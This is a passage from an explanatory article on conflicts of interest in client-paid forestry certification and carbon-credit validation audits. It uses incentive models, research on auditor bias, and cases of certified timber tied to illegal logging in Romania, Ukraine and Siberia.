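# Conflicts of interest in client-paid certification audits and carbon credit validation

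## Who audits whom, and who pays

In a certification audit, an outside firm checks an organisation against a written standard and issues a document that the organisation can show its customers. Buyers have to rely on these audits when they care about qualities they can't check by examining the product. Wood from a well-run forest looks the same as wood from a stripped one, and nobody can directly measure carbon dioxide that never reached the atmosphere.

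In timber and carbon credits, the organisation being audited usually chooses and pays its own auditor, an arrangement called the client-pays model. The auditor is called a certification body in forestry and a validation and verification body (VVB) in carbon. The rules in forestry come from standard-setters, of which the best known are the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). In carbon, crediting programs such as Verra and Gold Standard set the rules and also issue the credits. In both fields, an accreditation body assesses whether the auditors are competent and impartial.

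### From forest to label

FSC and PEFC date from the 1990s. They arose after environmentalists and regulators failed to agree on an international legal framework for forest conservation, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Certification is voluntary, and FSC leaves the audits to certification bodies. In FSC's *Forest Management Certification*, a web guide for US applicants, the first step is to contact one or more certification bodies for an estimate of cost and timeline. The company then picks one and signs an agreement with it.

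Suppose the company manages 25 separate tracts of similar forest, which FSC calls management units. If they total more than 10,000 hectares of plantation or 50,000 hectares of natural forest, the auditor normally does a pre-evaluation to look for major gaps before the main evaluation. The auditor does not visit every unit. FSC's *Specific Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) sets the minimum number of units to audit at 0.8 times the square root of the total, rounded up. That makes 4 units out of 25 (16%), but only 8 out of 100 (8%). Different formulas apply to groups of separate owners who share a certificate.

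Within the sampled units, the auditors read management plans and harvest records, interview workers, consult people with a stake in the forest, and inspect the sites they judge most at risk of a breach. When practice falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity and issues a demand for a remedy, often called a corrective action request. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) divides the remedy into a correction, which stops the breach, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. If workers are spraying a forbidden pesticide, the correction is to stop spraying, and the corrective action might be to change how the company buys chemicals and trains its crews.

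The company's deadline depends on the grade of the nonconformity. A major nonconformity defeats, or is likely to defeat, the purpose of the requirement, for example because it is systematic or long-running. The company must complete both the correction and the corrective action before certification. For a minor nonconformity, such as a temporary lapse, the company must complete the correction before certification, but the corrective action can wait until the next yearly audit.

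For a first certificate, at least one outside peer reviewer then reads the draft report and comments on whether the fieldwork was adequate and whether the findings justify the proposed decision. Small, lightly managed and community forests are exempt from this review. Staff of the certification body make the decision. FSC bars anyone with a financial interest in the outcome from taking part, though the client's fees help fund the staff's employer.

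The certificate lasts for up to five years, during which the auditor returns at least four times for surveillance, roughly once a year. On these visits the auditor needs to cover only half as many units as in the main evaluation. The auditor need not look for evidence that the company meets a requirement if an FSC-approved national risk assessment rates it as low risk and there has been no substantiated allegation or evidence of a breach. The report can then base its finding of conformity on the statement that "no evidence of nonconformity was observed". If the company misses the deadline for fixing a known nonconformity, the certification body must suspend the certificate.

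Putting the FSC label on a table requires more than a forest management certificate. That certificate is enough for an owner with nothing to sell, such as a national park. An owner who wants to sell timber as FSC certified needs a joint certificate, which also covers how the company tracks its wood as far as the forest gate or the point of sale. From there, each sawmill, trader or furniture maker that wants to pass on the FSC claim needs a chain of custody certificate. The auditor of such a business examines its sites, its product groups and how it accounts for certified material, but does not visit the forest.

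A chain of custody certificate also does not prove that any particular shipment is FSC certified. FSC requires the printed certificate to carry a disclaimer explaining this, and the buyer has to check for the FSC claim on the sales and delivery documents. The label on the table therefore depends on several separate audits, possibly by different certification bodies, each working for the business it audited.

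### From project to credit

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that a project removed from the atmosphere or kept from entering it. The buyer typically uses the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions and then retires it, which takes it out of circulation. Verra runs the largest crediting program. It accounted for 64% of all credits retired in 2024, according to *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S.

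A developer who wants to earn credits by protecting a forest from clearance first selects a methodology, which is a Verra-approved set of instructions for calculating the reductions from that type of project, and writes a project description. The developer then selects a VVB. Verra approves these firms sector by sector under its main program, the Verified Carbon Standard (VCS), so a firm approved for energy projects needs separate approval to audit a forest (*VCS Program Guide*, 2025). Verra's *VCS Project Lifecycle* places this choice before Verra lists the project publicly and opens a 30-day comment period. The developer and the VVB both receive any comments.

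The first audit is validation, a check of the project's design. The VVB assesses whether the project meets the program's rules and could deliver the reductions the developer forecasts. Verra then reviews the documents and sends any questions to the VVB, sometimes over several rounds, before registering the project.

The developer then monitors the forest over a set period and reports the resulting reductions. The second audit, verification, checks those results. Ostfeld points out that the firm that validated the design may also verify the results. Verra reviews this audit as it did the first. If it approves, the developer can request issuance, and Verra deposits credits with serial numbers in the developer's account.

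Developers may also request registration and approval of the first verification together. Verra then receives the project's design and first results at the same time, after the project has already been running. Verra issued version 5 of its standard in December 2025, but version 4.7 remains active until July 2027.

### The crediting formula

The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

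The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. Project emissions are what was emitted with the project in place. Leakage is the increase in emissions that the project causes elsewhere, for example when loggers who lose access to one forest log another instead.

Suppose the developer estimates that clearing would have released 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year. With the project in place, some clearing went on anyway and released 600 tonnes. Loggers who moved elsewhere released another 100. The project earns 1,000 − 600 − 100 = 300 credits. (Forest projects also have to put some of their credits into a buffer against later losses, such as fires, which leaves fewer to sell.)

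Project emissions are the only quantity on the right-hand side that anyone could observe. The baseline is counterfactual because it describes events that did not take place. Leakage is partly counterfactual too, since some of the logging next door might have happened anyway. The number of credits is very sensitive to the baseline. If clearing would really have released 800 tonnes, the project should have received 100 credits instead of 300, so a baseline one quarter too high tripled the number of credits.

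Additionality is the condition that the reduction would not have happened without the income from carbon credits. Programs usually treat it as a separate test, but it is closely tied to the baseline. If the owner would have protected the forest just as well without that income, the true baseline equals the project's emissions, and the project should receive no credits, even if the developer monitored the trees carefully.

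### Who pays whom

The first payment goes from client to auditor. Bureau Veritas, a large testing and certification firm, lists client payments as its source of funding in its *FSC® certification documents and standards*, and breaks the price into audit days, travel, administrative and technical work, and FSC's own fees. FSC allows a certification body to maintain a company's certificate only if the company keeps paying its fees on time.

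FSC charges the certification bodies that conduct audits an annual administration fee, and they recover the cost from their clients. When FSC (2025) announced a 5.7% increase from January 2026, in line with inflation, it asked the certification bodies to inform certificate holders and adjust their prices.

Carbon developers pay the VVB and, separately, the crediting program. Verra charges them to open an account, list and register a project, review a verification, issue credits and add labels to them. Other programs have similar fees. ACR (2026), an American crediting program, charges $2,000 for a listing review and $5,000 for a validation review done before verification. Review fees do not depend on the outcome, and Verra has kept them when it rejected a project. By contrast, Verra charges its issuance fee on every credit it issues. Ostfeld reports that issuance fees brought in $23 million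 in 2023, nearly 80% of Verra's revenue.

Auditors pay fees as well. A VVB that wants to work on Gold Standard projects pays Gold Standard $8,000 to review its application, and ACR charges $2,500. VVBs also pay the bodies that accredit them. India's national board for accrediting certification bodies charges a nonrefundable fee to apply for a first accreditation, ranging from 100,000 rupees for the smallest Indian firms to 250,000 for the largest (NABCB, *Fee Structure for Accreditation of Validation and Verification Bodies (VVB)*, 2025).

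The central conflict of interest in the client-pays model is that auditors earn their income from the companies they check, crediting programs from the projects they approve, and accreditation bodies, at least in part, from the auditors they assess. Furniture buyers and airline passengers are not parties to these transactions and pay only indirectly, through the price of the wood or the carbon credit.

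### What an audit opinion covers

An audit opinion states that a client meets certain written criteria, according to the evidence the auditor gathered. FSC defines a certificate as a document indicating that "adequate confidence is provided" that a process conforms to a standard. For forests, it describes the aim more narrowly, as assurance that there is "no major failure" in any management unit. A certified forest can have minor failings, and the company may still be working on their causes.

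The first limit on auditors is the criteria they apply. They have no ground for refusing a certificate because they dislike a practice that the standard permits. The consequences can be large in carbon crediting, where the methodology largely determines the number of credits. Ostfeld cites research on forest methodologies in which the same project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one as under another. Two VVBs could each approve one of these totals without making a mistake.

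Sampling also limits the audit. In the example of the 25 tracts, the auditor visited 4 and inferred that the other 21 also met the standard. That inference may well be sound, since the auditor also examines the management system that is supposed to govern every tract the certificate covers.

Audits also differ in their level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor claims. Auditors commonly distinguish between reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and limited assurance, for which they do less work and report only that they saw nothing to suggest a material error. An error is material if it is big enough to matter to someone relying on the result, so an opinion can be correct even if the figures contain smaller errors.

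Few shoppers read a label as the result of an audit of a company's management and records. Bob Bancroft, a biologist and former forestry auditor in Nova Scotia, told ICIJ that people who see a green label in the grocery store feel relieved and buy with "a clear conscience". This is one man's impression rather than a survey, but shoppers could easily assume that the product itself was audited, because it carries the label.

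Carbon programs make the broader reading easier. Verra's *VCS Program Details* says that validation, verification and Verra's own review together "confirm that each unit reflects these characteristics", which include being additional and robustly quantified. But the VVB doesn't examine individual credits. It gives an opinion on a project's design and on the total reductions reported for a period, and Verra turns that total into numbered units. The *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets a quality threshold for credits, describes the VVB's work as an independent "conformity assessment". In the worked example above, a VVB that found the 1,000-tonne baseline in line with the methodology could properly approve all 300 credits, even if the forest would have lost only 800 tonnes without the project.

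## Why a client-paid auditor may find less

The VVB in the example above followed the rules, and the excess credits came from the methodology. But the client-pays model could also lead auditors to overlook breaches of the rules. An auditor may approve a bad project because it fears losing the client. The client may seek out an auditor who is already lenient. An auditor who tries to be fair may still interpret ambiguous evidence the way the client does.

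### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Suppose an auditor finds that a project should fail. Refusing to approve it may cost the auditor the client's future business, while approving it may lead to a scandal or a suspension if someone finds out. An auditor who cares only about money gains by approving when

q × V > p × L

where q is the chance that refusal loses the client, V is the value of the client's future fees (after the cost of doing the work), p is the chance that someone exposes the bad approval, and L is the auditor's loss if that happens.

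In a hypothetical example, a client is worth $200,000 in future profit, and a refusal has a 50% chance of driving it away. Refusing then costs the auditor $100,000 on average. If exposure would cost $2 million and has a 10% chance of happening, approving costs $200,000 on average, so the auditor does better to refuse. At a 5% chance of exposure, the two cost the same. At 1%, approving costs only $20,000, which leaves the auditor $80,000 better off than refusing. Only a loss of more than $10 million would then deter the auditor, and that may be more than a small firm is worth. Since a firm can't lose more than everything it has, heavier penalties stop working when the chance of exposure falls below a certain level.

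The chance of exposure probably depends on what the auditor overlooks. A journalist who visits a certified forest could find an illegal clear-cut. An inflated baseline is harder to expose, because the auditor can always reply that the estimate looked reasonable at the time.

Real auditors may give exposure even less weight than they do in the model. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that an auditor who refuses a client disappoints people they work with and loses income right away, whereas exposure may come years later or never. People who face a certain loss often prefer to gamble on a larger but uncertain one. A partner may also have more to lose than the firm, because the partner's career can depend on a single client whose loss the firm could easily survive.

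Cynthia Giles says in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that carbon auditors know developers are unlikely to rehire them if they reject many credits. Giles ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama and has reviewed 95 over-credited projects with the law professor Cary Coglianese. Her remark is an informed judgment about q, not a measurement of it.

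### Emissions tests in New York

Like companies that hire their own auditors, car owners in New York State choose and pay the private station, often a repair garage, that tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Losing an $11 test hardly matters to a garage, but the owner may also take their repair work elsewhere, which for a Jeep Grand Cherokee comes to more than $2,200 a year.

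If stations pass dirty cars to keep customers, they should do it more where customers have other stations nearby. Bennett and colleagues found that the pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points with each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Since 7% of cars failed overall, this means about 1 in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect is small, but it measures only the leniency that one more competitor adds. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York, which Bennett and colleagues cite, estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

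Pass rates might be higher in busy districts for other reasons, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours, so the researchers looked at cases where a station had little to gain from leniency. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at the 442 stations that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch stations. The effect was also concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which mechanics can more easily get through the test by erasing stored fault codes. These patterns are hard to explain unless stations were cheating to keep customers.

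New stations, which still had to win their customers, responded more strongly to rivals than established ones did. This counts against trying to improve auditing by letting more firms compete for the work. In the model, competition raises q because a disappointed client has more auditors to switch to.

New York policed its stations, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109 in 2010 after inspections and consumer complaints. Carbon auditors could face even more pressure from clients, because a large developer may provide a sizeable share of a VVB's business, while one motorist provides a tiny share of a garage's.

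### Shopping for a lenient auditor

The explanations so far require the auditor to do something wrong. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show mathematically how clients can get inflated results from honest raters. In their model, a company that wants to sell a security can obtain several credit ratings and publish only the best. Each agency's ratings are right on average, but the published ratings are too high.

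Suppose a carbon project has saved 1,000 tonnes, and honest auditors' estimates follow a bell curve centred on that figure, with a standard deviation of 200 tonnes. A developer who picks one auditor at random gets an estimate of 1,000 tonnes on average. A developer who can see three estimates and use the highest gets about 1,170 on average, and with five estimates about 1,230. If the standard deviation were only 20 tonnes, the highest of three would average about 1,017, so the developer would gain little by shopping around.

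Clients therefore gain from shopping around when honest auditors disagree widely. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why credit ratings became inflated so long after companies began paying for them in the 1970s. They argue that newer securities were more complex, so agencies' ratings of them differed more. If they are right, the client-pays model may do little harm when auditors check something simple but a good deal of harm when they check something open to interpretation, such as a deforestation baseline.

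A carbon developer normally hires one VVB for an audit, rather than paying for several and keeping the best. But developers can learn from one another which VVBs tend to accept which assumptions. VVBs that read the rules generously would then win more work and strict ones would win less, even if none of them ever changed its judgment of a project. An investigator would find no corruption, because every auditor would have given an honest opinion.

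### Bias without corruption

The 2006 paper by Moore and colleagues argues that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors and that unconscious bias is much more common. People look harder for faults in evidence they dislike than in evidence they welcome, usually without noticing. The paper calls the gradual result "moral seduction". In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts that too, since objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. After a few years the auditor may be helping to hide a clear violation. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Something similar could happen to a forest auditor who returns every year, or to a VVB that verifies the results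 of a project whose design it validated.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

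The gap is modest, but the auditors had no fees or real client at stake. They had also just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which presumably made them more wary of bias. But when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Having them value the items before judging the company's figures also made no detectable difference. That counts somewhat against the common suspicion that people accept someone else's biased figures more readily than they would produce biased figures themselves.

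A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. The researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, playing the buyer of a company, its seller and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value for the experimenter, who paid a bonus for estimates close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents still averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. An agent who was knowingly slanting the advice would have dropped the slant to earn the bonus. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

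How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee were also biased, so acting for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. But if the result holds for professional auditors, a fixed fee won't make them impartial as long as they think of the developer as their client.

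Nelson criticized the 2006 paper's case for reform, arguing that the auditing profession deserved more trust and that researchers should collect more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. They had already conceded in the original paper that there was only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

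### Who pays for factory audits

Some better data comes from factories that supply Western brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. One large auditing company did all of them. The brand paid for some, and the factory or its agent paid for others. The study compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for differences such as audit team size. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or 5.9 instead of 6.5.

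Unlike the field experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, this study did not assign the payer at random. The researchers included the payer as a control variable because they were mainly studying who the auditors were. But the brand decided who would pay in nearly all cases, and interviews suggested that its choice did not depend on how well the factory was doing. That makes it less likely that better factories tended to pay for their own audits.

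An 8% drop is about as large as the other effects in the study. Audit teams with both men and women found 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams that included someone who had audited the factory before found 4% fewer. But the brands usually chose which factories to audit, and the factories could seldom shop for an auditor. A timber company or carbon developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the full effect of the client-pays model could be larger than 8%. The study doesn't show whether auditors feared losing business or unconsciously sided with whoever was paying.

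### When reputation restrains auditors

The best argument for client-paid auditors is that they have a reputation to protect. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that this makes large audit firms more independent, since a large firm that compromises an audit for one client risks losing the fees from all its others.

A larger audit firm could have more reason not to bend its findings, because it has more business to lose. This example again uses the invented client worth $200,000 and the 50% chance of losing it, and assumes that exposure would drive away every other client. A firm with 10 such clients has $1.8 million of other business at stake, so it gains by bending its findings if the chance of exposure is below about 5.6%. A firm with 1,000 such clients has nearly $200 million at stake and gains only if the chance is below about 0.05%.

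Some clients do leave an auditor after a scandal. In 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, an affiliate of the accounting firm PwC, for two months over its role in a fraud. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, by Skinner and Srinivasan, found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left. Lawsuits against auditors played almost no role in Japan, so the paper attributes the departures to reputation, although some clients may have left only because they needed an auditor that was allowed to work. *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, found that KPMG also lost clients at a higher rate after the public learned in 2017 that it had received leaked information about regulators' inspections.

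Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and had a great deal to lose, as DeAngelo said large firms do. Its leaders still overruled what the internal group responsible for upholding its standards had recommended on Enron. The firm shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

The value of a reputation for strictness also depends on what clients want from an auditor. A company that raises money benefits from an auditor its investors trust, because investors lose money if the accounts are false. ChuoAoyama's larger and faster-growing clients were the most likely to leave, which fits this explanation. But a motorist with a high-emission car wants it to pass the test, so a garage with a reputation for strictness loses customers.

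Timber and carbon audits may be closer to the garage example. Someone buying a certified table sees the FSC logo and probably never learns who audited the forest. Companies that buy carbon credits want many of them at low prices, as Coglianese points out in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast, and they can keep citing a worthless credit until someone exposes the project. Some buyers look for better credits to avoid that embarrassment. But the damage from a scandal spreads well beyond the auditor responsible. The podcast's host puts the global offset market at about $2 billion in 2021 and $500 million in 2024, after years of doubts about credit quality. Careful auditors lost business in that slump too, so a careless auditor bears only part of the damage from its mistakes.

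### The crediting program's own interest

A crediting program reviews every audit before issuing credits, so it could catch what a lenient VVB lets through. But Verra earns most of its revenue from issuance fees, and the inflated baseline in the earlier example would have tripled those fees along with the credits. However, Verra has more to lose from a collapse in trust than any single VVB, because its name is on every credit it issues.

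Verra drew more criticism when it launched a pilot that lets developers pay to have their verification reviewed sooner. According to ESG Post's *Verra trials fast-track queue for carbon project reviews*, the price is $10,000 for projects expecting fewer than 100,000 credits, $25,000 for up to 300,000 and $50,000 above that. Developers also pay a deposit of half their expected issuance fees, up to $50,000, which Verra deducts from the final bill. Only projects on their second or later verification qualify. Verra scheduled the pilot to run through September 2026.

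*A Letter from Verra CEO Mandy Rambharos* defends the scheme. Rambharos wrote that developers and buyers had asked for a clear way to handle urgent cases, that every project gets the same technical review, and that paying does not guarantee approval. The priority fees go into a fund for more reviewers, which should shorten the wait for everyone. VVBs can't see which projects have paid, so the scheme should not pressure them to hurry. She also denied that money influences reviews, arguing that Verra is a nonprofit with an environmental mission.

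Most of this reasonably answers the charge that developers can buy approval. The priority fee buys an earlier place in the queue, and the deposit only brings forward a payment that developers would owe anyway if Verra issued the credits. The appeal to nonprofit status is weaker, because although Verra has no shareholders, it still pays its staff largely out of issuance fees.

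## Certified timber and illegal logging

Campaigners and journalists have repeatedly traced illegal or tainted wood to certified companies. In the four cases below, the certificates covered a wood processor in Romania, state forests in Ukraine, leased forests in Siberia and traders who import teak from Myanmar.

### Schweighofer in Romania

Holzindustrie Schweighofer, now called HS Timber, is an Austrian wood processor that came to dominate Romania's timber industry and could sell its products under the FSC label. In 2015 it was criticized after an undercover investigator filmed its managers offering bonuses for illegal wood. The Romanian government then found that the company had received thousands of tonnes of illegal timber, according to Earthsight, a British nonprofit that investigates environmental crime.

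The conservation group WWF complained to FSC about Schweighofer, and FSC appointed a panel of experts. After nearly a year, the panel reported "clear and convincing evidence" against the company, according to Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation*. Schweighofer had routinely bought illegally harvested wood, had not adequately checked whether its wood was legal, and had encouraged illegal logging through its bonuses. The panel told FSC to disassociate from the company, which means cutting all ties with it.

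FSC's board instead put Schweighofer on two months' probation, during which the company could keep selling labelled products. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, said the board had taken into account the company's recent improvements to its checks. FSC cut ties with Schweighofer in February 2017, according to the references in Earthsight's *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025).

FSC learned of the case from an undercover film and a complaint rather than from the company's auditors, but auditors of a wood processor don't inspect its suppliers' forests. The case is therefore better evidence of the certificate's narrow scope and the board's reluctance to expel a large company than of a lenient auditor.

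### Ukrainian beech in IKEA chairs

In *Flatpacked Forests* (2020), Earthsight traced several of IKEA's beech chairs to state forests in the Ukrainian Carpathians. The state forestry enterprise in Velyky Bychkiv manages more than 50,000 hectares there and held an FSC certificate. It sold nearly three-quarters of its commercial beech to VGSM, a local factory that worked almost entirely for IKEA. VGSM and the Romanian company that finished many of the chairs were also certified.

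The main dispute was over sanitary felling, which means removing dead, diseased or damaged trees to protect the rest of the forest. Ukrainian law restricts it from 1 April to 15 June, when animals are breeding. State environmental inspectors found that the enterprise had illegally licensed sanitary felling on 109 sites between April and June 2018. Earthsight calculated that more than half of the saleable wood harvested during the ban was illegal, and that the enterprise continued at the same rate in 2019 and 2020. FSC's auditors had reported none of this. IKEA and its suppliers denied wrongdoing.

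FSC first replied that the enterprise had done nothing wrong. According to FSC's *FAQ* (2020), the auditors interpreted the law as banning sanitary felling only in areas the local authority had designated. The law was odd, since it allowed other kinds of logging in the same months. But the inspectorate disagreed with the auditors' interpretation, and one of its officials confirmed in The Guardian's *Timber from unsustainable logging allegedly being sold in EU as ethical* that the 2018 felling had led to a fine. The auditors had adopted the interpretation that suited their client, and FSC asked the authorities for a ruling only after Earthsight's report.

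FSC later changed its position, stating in *Silence Has Been Broken* (2022) that the ban applies to all forests and that some certificate holders had broken the law. It gave the auditors the evidence and told them to investigate, which led to ten suspensions.

### Sanitary felling in Siberia

Earthsight's *IKEA’s House of Horrors* (2021) linked IKEA children's furniture to forests in the Siberian province of Irkutsk. Companies owned by Evgeny Bakurov, a businessman and politician, leased the forests from the state. One of his companies, Vilis, had held an FSC certificate for 95,000 hectares since December 2010. A Russian firm, Forest Certification, audited Vilis and returned 13 times over the next decade.

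Bakurov's companies used sanitary felling to log protected forests, including strips along lakes and rivers. Changes to the leases had greatly increased how much Vilis could cut, and courts ruled the changes to three of its five leases illegal. Earthsight estimated that 86% of the timber cut in the certified area in 2019 came from illegal sanitary felling in protected forests.

The auditors' published reports ran to 234 pages. They recorded the number of ambulances at the local hospital, a fuel tank in the wrong place and the higher felling limits, but not the prosecutors' allegations or the court rulings, which were public.

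Forest Certification replied that its inspections of sanitary felling sites had found no violations. FSC did not require specialist checks for tree disease at each site, so the firm relied mainly on official documents and on consulting local people. The firm also complained that Russian officials had suddenly reclassified legal practices as illegal. That might excuse its earlier reports, but not its silence after a court ruled against Vilis in April 2019.

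FSC ended the certificate eight days after learning of the findings, according to Earthsight's *The illegal Russian wood hidden inside Ikea children’s furniture*. By then the certificate covered one lease, down from five. On the day the report came out, FSC also halted sales of wood from sanitary felling in the region, a step it described as unrelated. Earthsight doubts that either measure went far enough (*Ikea, FSC actions on Siberia illegal logging scandal are a start*).

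In a letter to Earthsight, *How FSC addresses weak forest law enforcement in Russia*, Carstensen (2021) wrote that FSC was "not directly accountable for non-compliance of third parties". He also described a proposal to make auditors check, in the field or on satellite images, whether sanitary felling was properly authorised. IKEA maintained that its wood was legal but dropped Bakurov's companies. It also temporarily banned wood from firms that use sanitary felling in Siberia and the Russian Far East, according to Mongabay's *Laundering machine furniture giant Ikea implicated in logging protected Siberian forests* (2021).

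### Teak from Myanmar

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in 2021, and the trade in natural resources helps finance its rule. ICIJ found that yacht-deck makers and timber traders in the United States, Italy and New Zealand were still advertising green labels while importing teak from Myanmar.

FSC's *Response to recent media report by ICIJ* (2023) points out that Myanmar has no FSC-certified forests, so no FSC auditor had approved the logging and no genuine FSC teak can come from there. But FSC acknowledged that some of its certificate holders trade in both certified and uncertified teak. A chain of custody certificate allows this as long as they make no FSC claim about the uncertified wood. An auditor could therefore find such a company fully compliant, while a customer who saw the FSC logo in its brochure might assume that the deck was certified.

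FSC said that Assurance Services International (ASI), which accredits its auditors, was checking the entire certified teak trade for false claims and that FSC would publish the results.

### What Deforestation Inc. counted

The teak findings came from Deforestation Inc. (2023), a nine-month investigation by ICIJ and 39 media partners. The reporters searched inspection records, data on environmental violations and court filings about companies in at least 50 countries. They found that communities, campaigners, government agencies or others had accused more than 340 certified forest products companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. They also identified 48 auditing firms that had certified companies facing charges such as using false permits or logging in protected reserves.

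About 50 of the companies held certificates when a government agency fined or convicted them. This figure is stronger evidence than the larger one, which includes unproven accusations. Both are probably too low, since many government databases don't name the companies involved.

The count doesn't measure how common wrongdoing is among certified companies, because the reporters could find only companies that someone had already accused. FSC alone has about 60,000 certificate holders, and 340 would be less than 1% of them. The reporters also didn't compare these companies with uncertified ones, or client-paid auditors with auditors paid in other ways. Linda Brown, a co-founder of the auditing firm SCS Global Services, said that critics were using exceptions to prove a rule.

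ICIJ's evidence against auditors is stronger where violations were already on record. In Finland, courts had fined two forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas. Their auditors left the fines out of their reports, and both companies kept their certificates. In Indonesia, a forest-monitoring network reported that auditors had missed violations by at least 160 companies over a decade.

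### How illegal felling passes an audit

Forest companies usually know when the auditor is coming. FSC's Ukrainian website listed every planned audit of a forestry enterprise, which helps local people take part but also gives managers time to prepare. A forester at a certified Ukrainian enterprise told Earthsight that the inspection was a "dog and pony show" and that auditors and managers went to a summerhouse in the woods afterwards to eat and drink. This is one anonymous witness's account, so it can't show how common the practice was.

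Auditors also visit only a few sites. In its 2020 reply, FSC conceded that certification bodies had no common method for choosing sites and that logistics and time affected the choice. Suppose a company has felled trees on 400 sites, 20 of them illegally, and the auditor visits 10 at random. The chance of missing every illegal site is about 60%. If half the sites were illegal, the chance would be less than 1 in 1,000. Small samples can therefore miss occasional offences, but are very unlikely to miss illegal felling on the scale that Earthsight reported in Siberia.

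A better explanation for Siberia is that the auditors accepted official papers. An auditor who sees a valid sanitary permit may have no easy way to tell whether the trees were sick once they are gone. WWF examined 297 of the expert reports that Russian law requires before sanitary felling in Irkutsk and found violations in 96% of them. Its experts suspected that many of the specialists who signed the reports had never visited the sites. Scoop's *Destructive Logging*, a press release about Ukraine, describes seven plots in one state enterprise that had permits for sanitary clear-cuts, four of which contained no weak or damaged trees.

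FSC's rules also let companies limit what auditors examined. A company had to declare every forest it controlled, but the auditor didn't have to check that the declaration was complete. Three other Bakurov companies never appeared in Vilis's public audit summaries. A court had jailed a forest official for falsely certifying that trees on land leased by one of these companies were diseased.

### Volumes that nobody reconciles

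Uncertified wood can also get the label after it leaves the forest. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 cubic metres of certified planks from a sawmill and 2,000 cubic metres of uncertified planks elsewhere. The trader sells 1,000 cubic metres to each of three furniture makers and puts an FSC claim on all three invoices. If certified planks sell for $30 more per cubic metre, the trader earns an extra $60,000 from the false claims.

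The sawmill's auditor sees a genuine sale of 1,000 cubic metres. Each furniture maker's auditor sees a purchase of 1,000 cubic metres from a supplier with a valid certificate. The trader's own auditor could compare purchases with sales, but the trader can leave two of the invoices out of the file. To catch the fraud, someone would have to compare the 3,000 cubic metres that the three furniture makers bought in total with the 1,000 that the sawmill sold.

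Nobody routinely checks whether traded volumes match. Companies don't have to report to FSC the volumes they trade, according to Mongabay, and auditors review each trader's invoices only once a year. Phil Guillery, FSC's director of system integrity from 2011 to 2021, told Holst in *Former FSC Integrity Director* that auditors checked whether the supplier was certified but not whether the volumes matched. His team developed an online platform to match them, but FSC never adopted it, partly because of data privacy objections.

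FSC investigates selected supply chains by collecting volume figures from every company that handled a product, a process it calls transaction verification. Peter Feilberg, who runs the nonprofit Preferred by Nature, told Mongabay that this can take one to two years and covers a tiny share of the trade.

These checks can work when FSC acts on them. Guillery said that nearly every snowboard in Europe and the United States once carried an FSC label and that almost all of those claims were false. FSC says it uncovered the problem itself, in the trade in paulownia, a light wood used in the boards. From 2021, FSC required sellers to trace certified paulownia back to the forest. When it checked the trade again in 2022, it found only one company making false claims.

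Matching sales would not catch a logger who lies about the harvest. Vilis reported logging nearly 9,400 hectares from 2014 to 2019, but Earthsight could find only 6,300 on satellite images. The gap corresponds to 535,000 cubic metres of wood, about a third of the reported harvest. Earthsight thinks the company most likely passed off wood from uncertified forests as its own. The same method came within 6% of the reported area on a nearby lease, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap, though Earthsight said there could be an innocent reason.

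### The $30 billion estimate and the Panama vote

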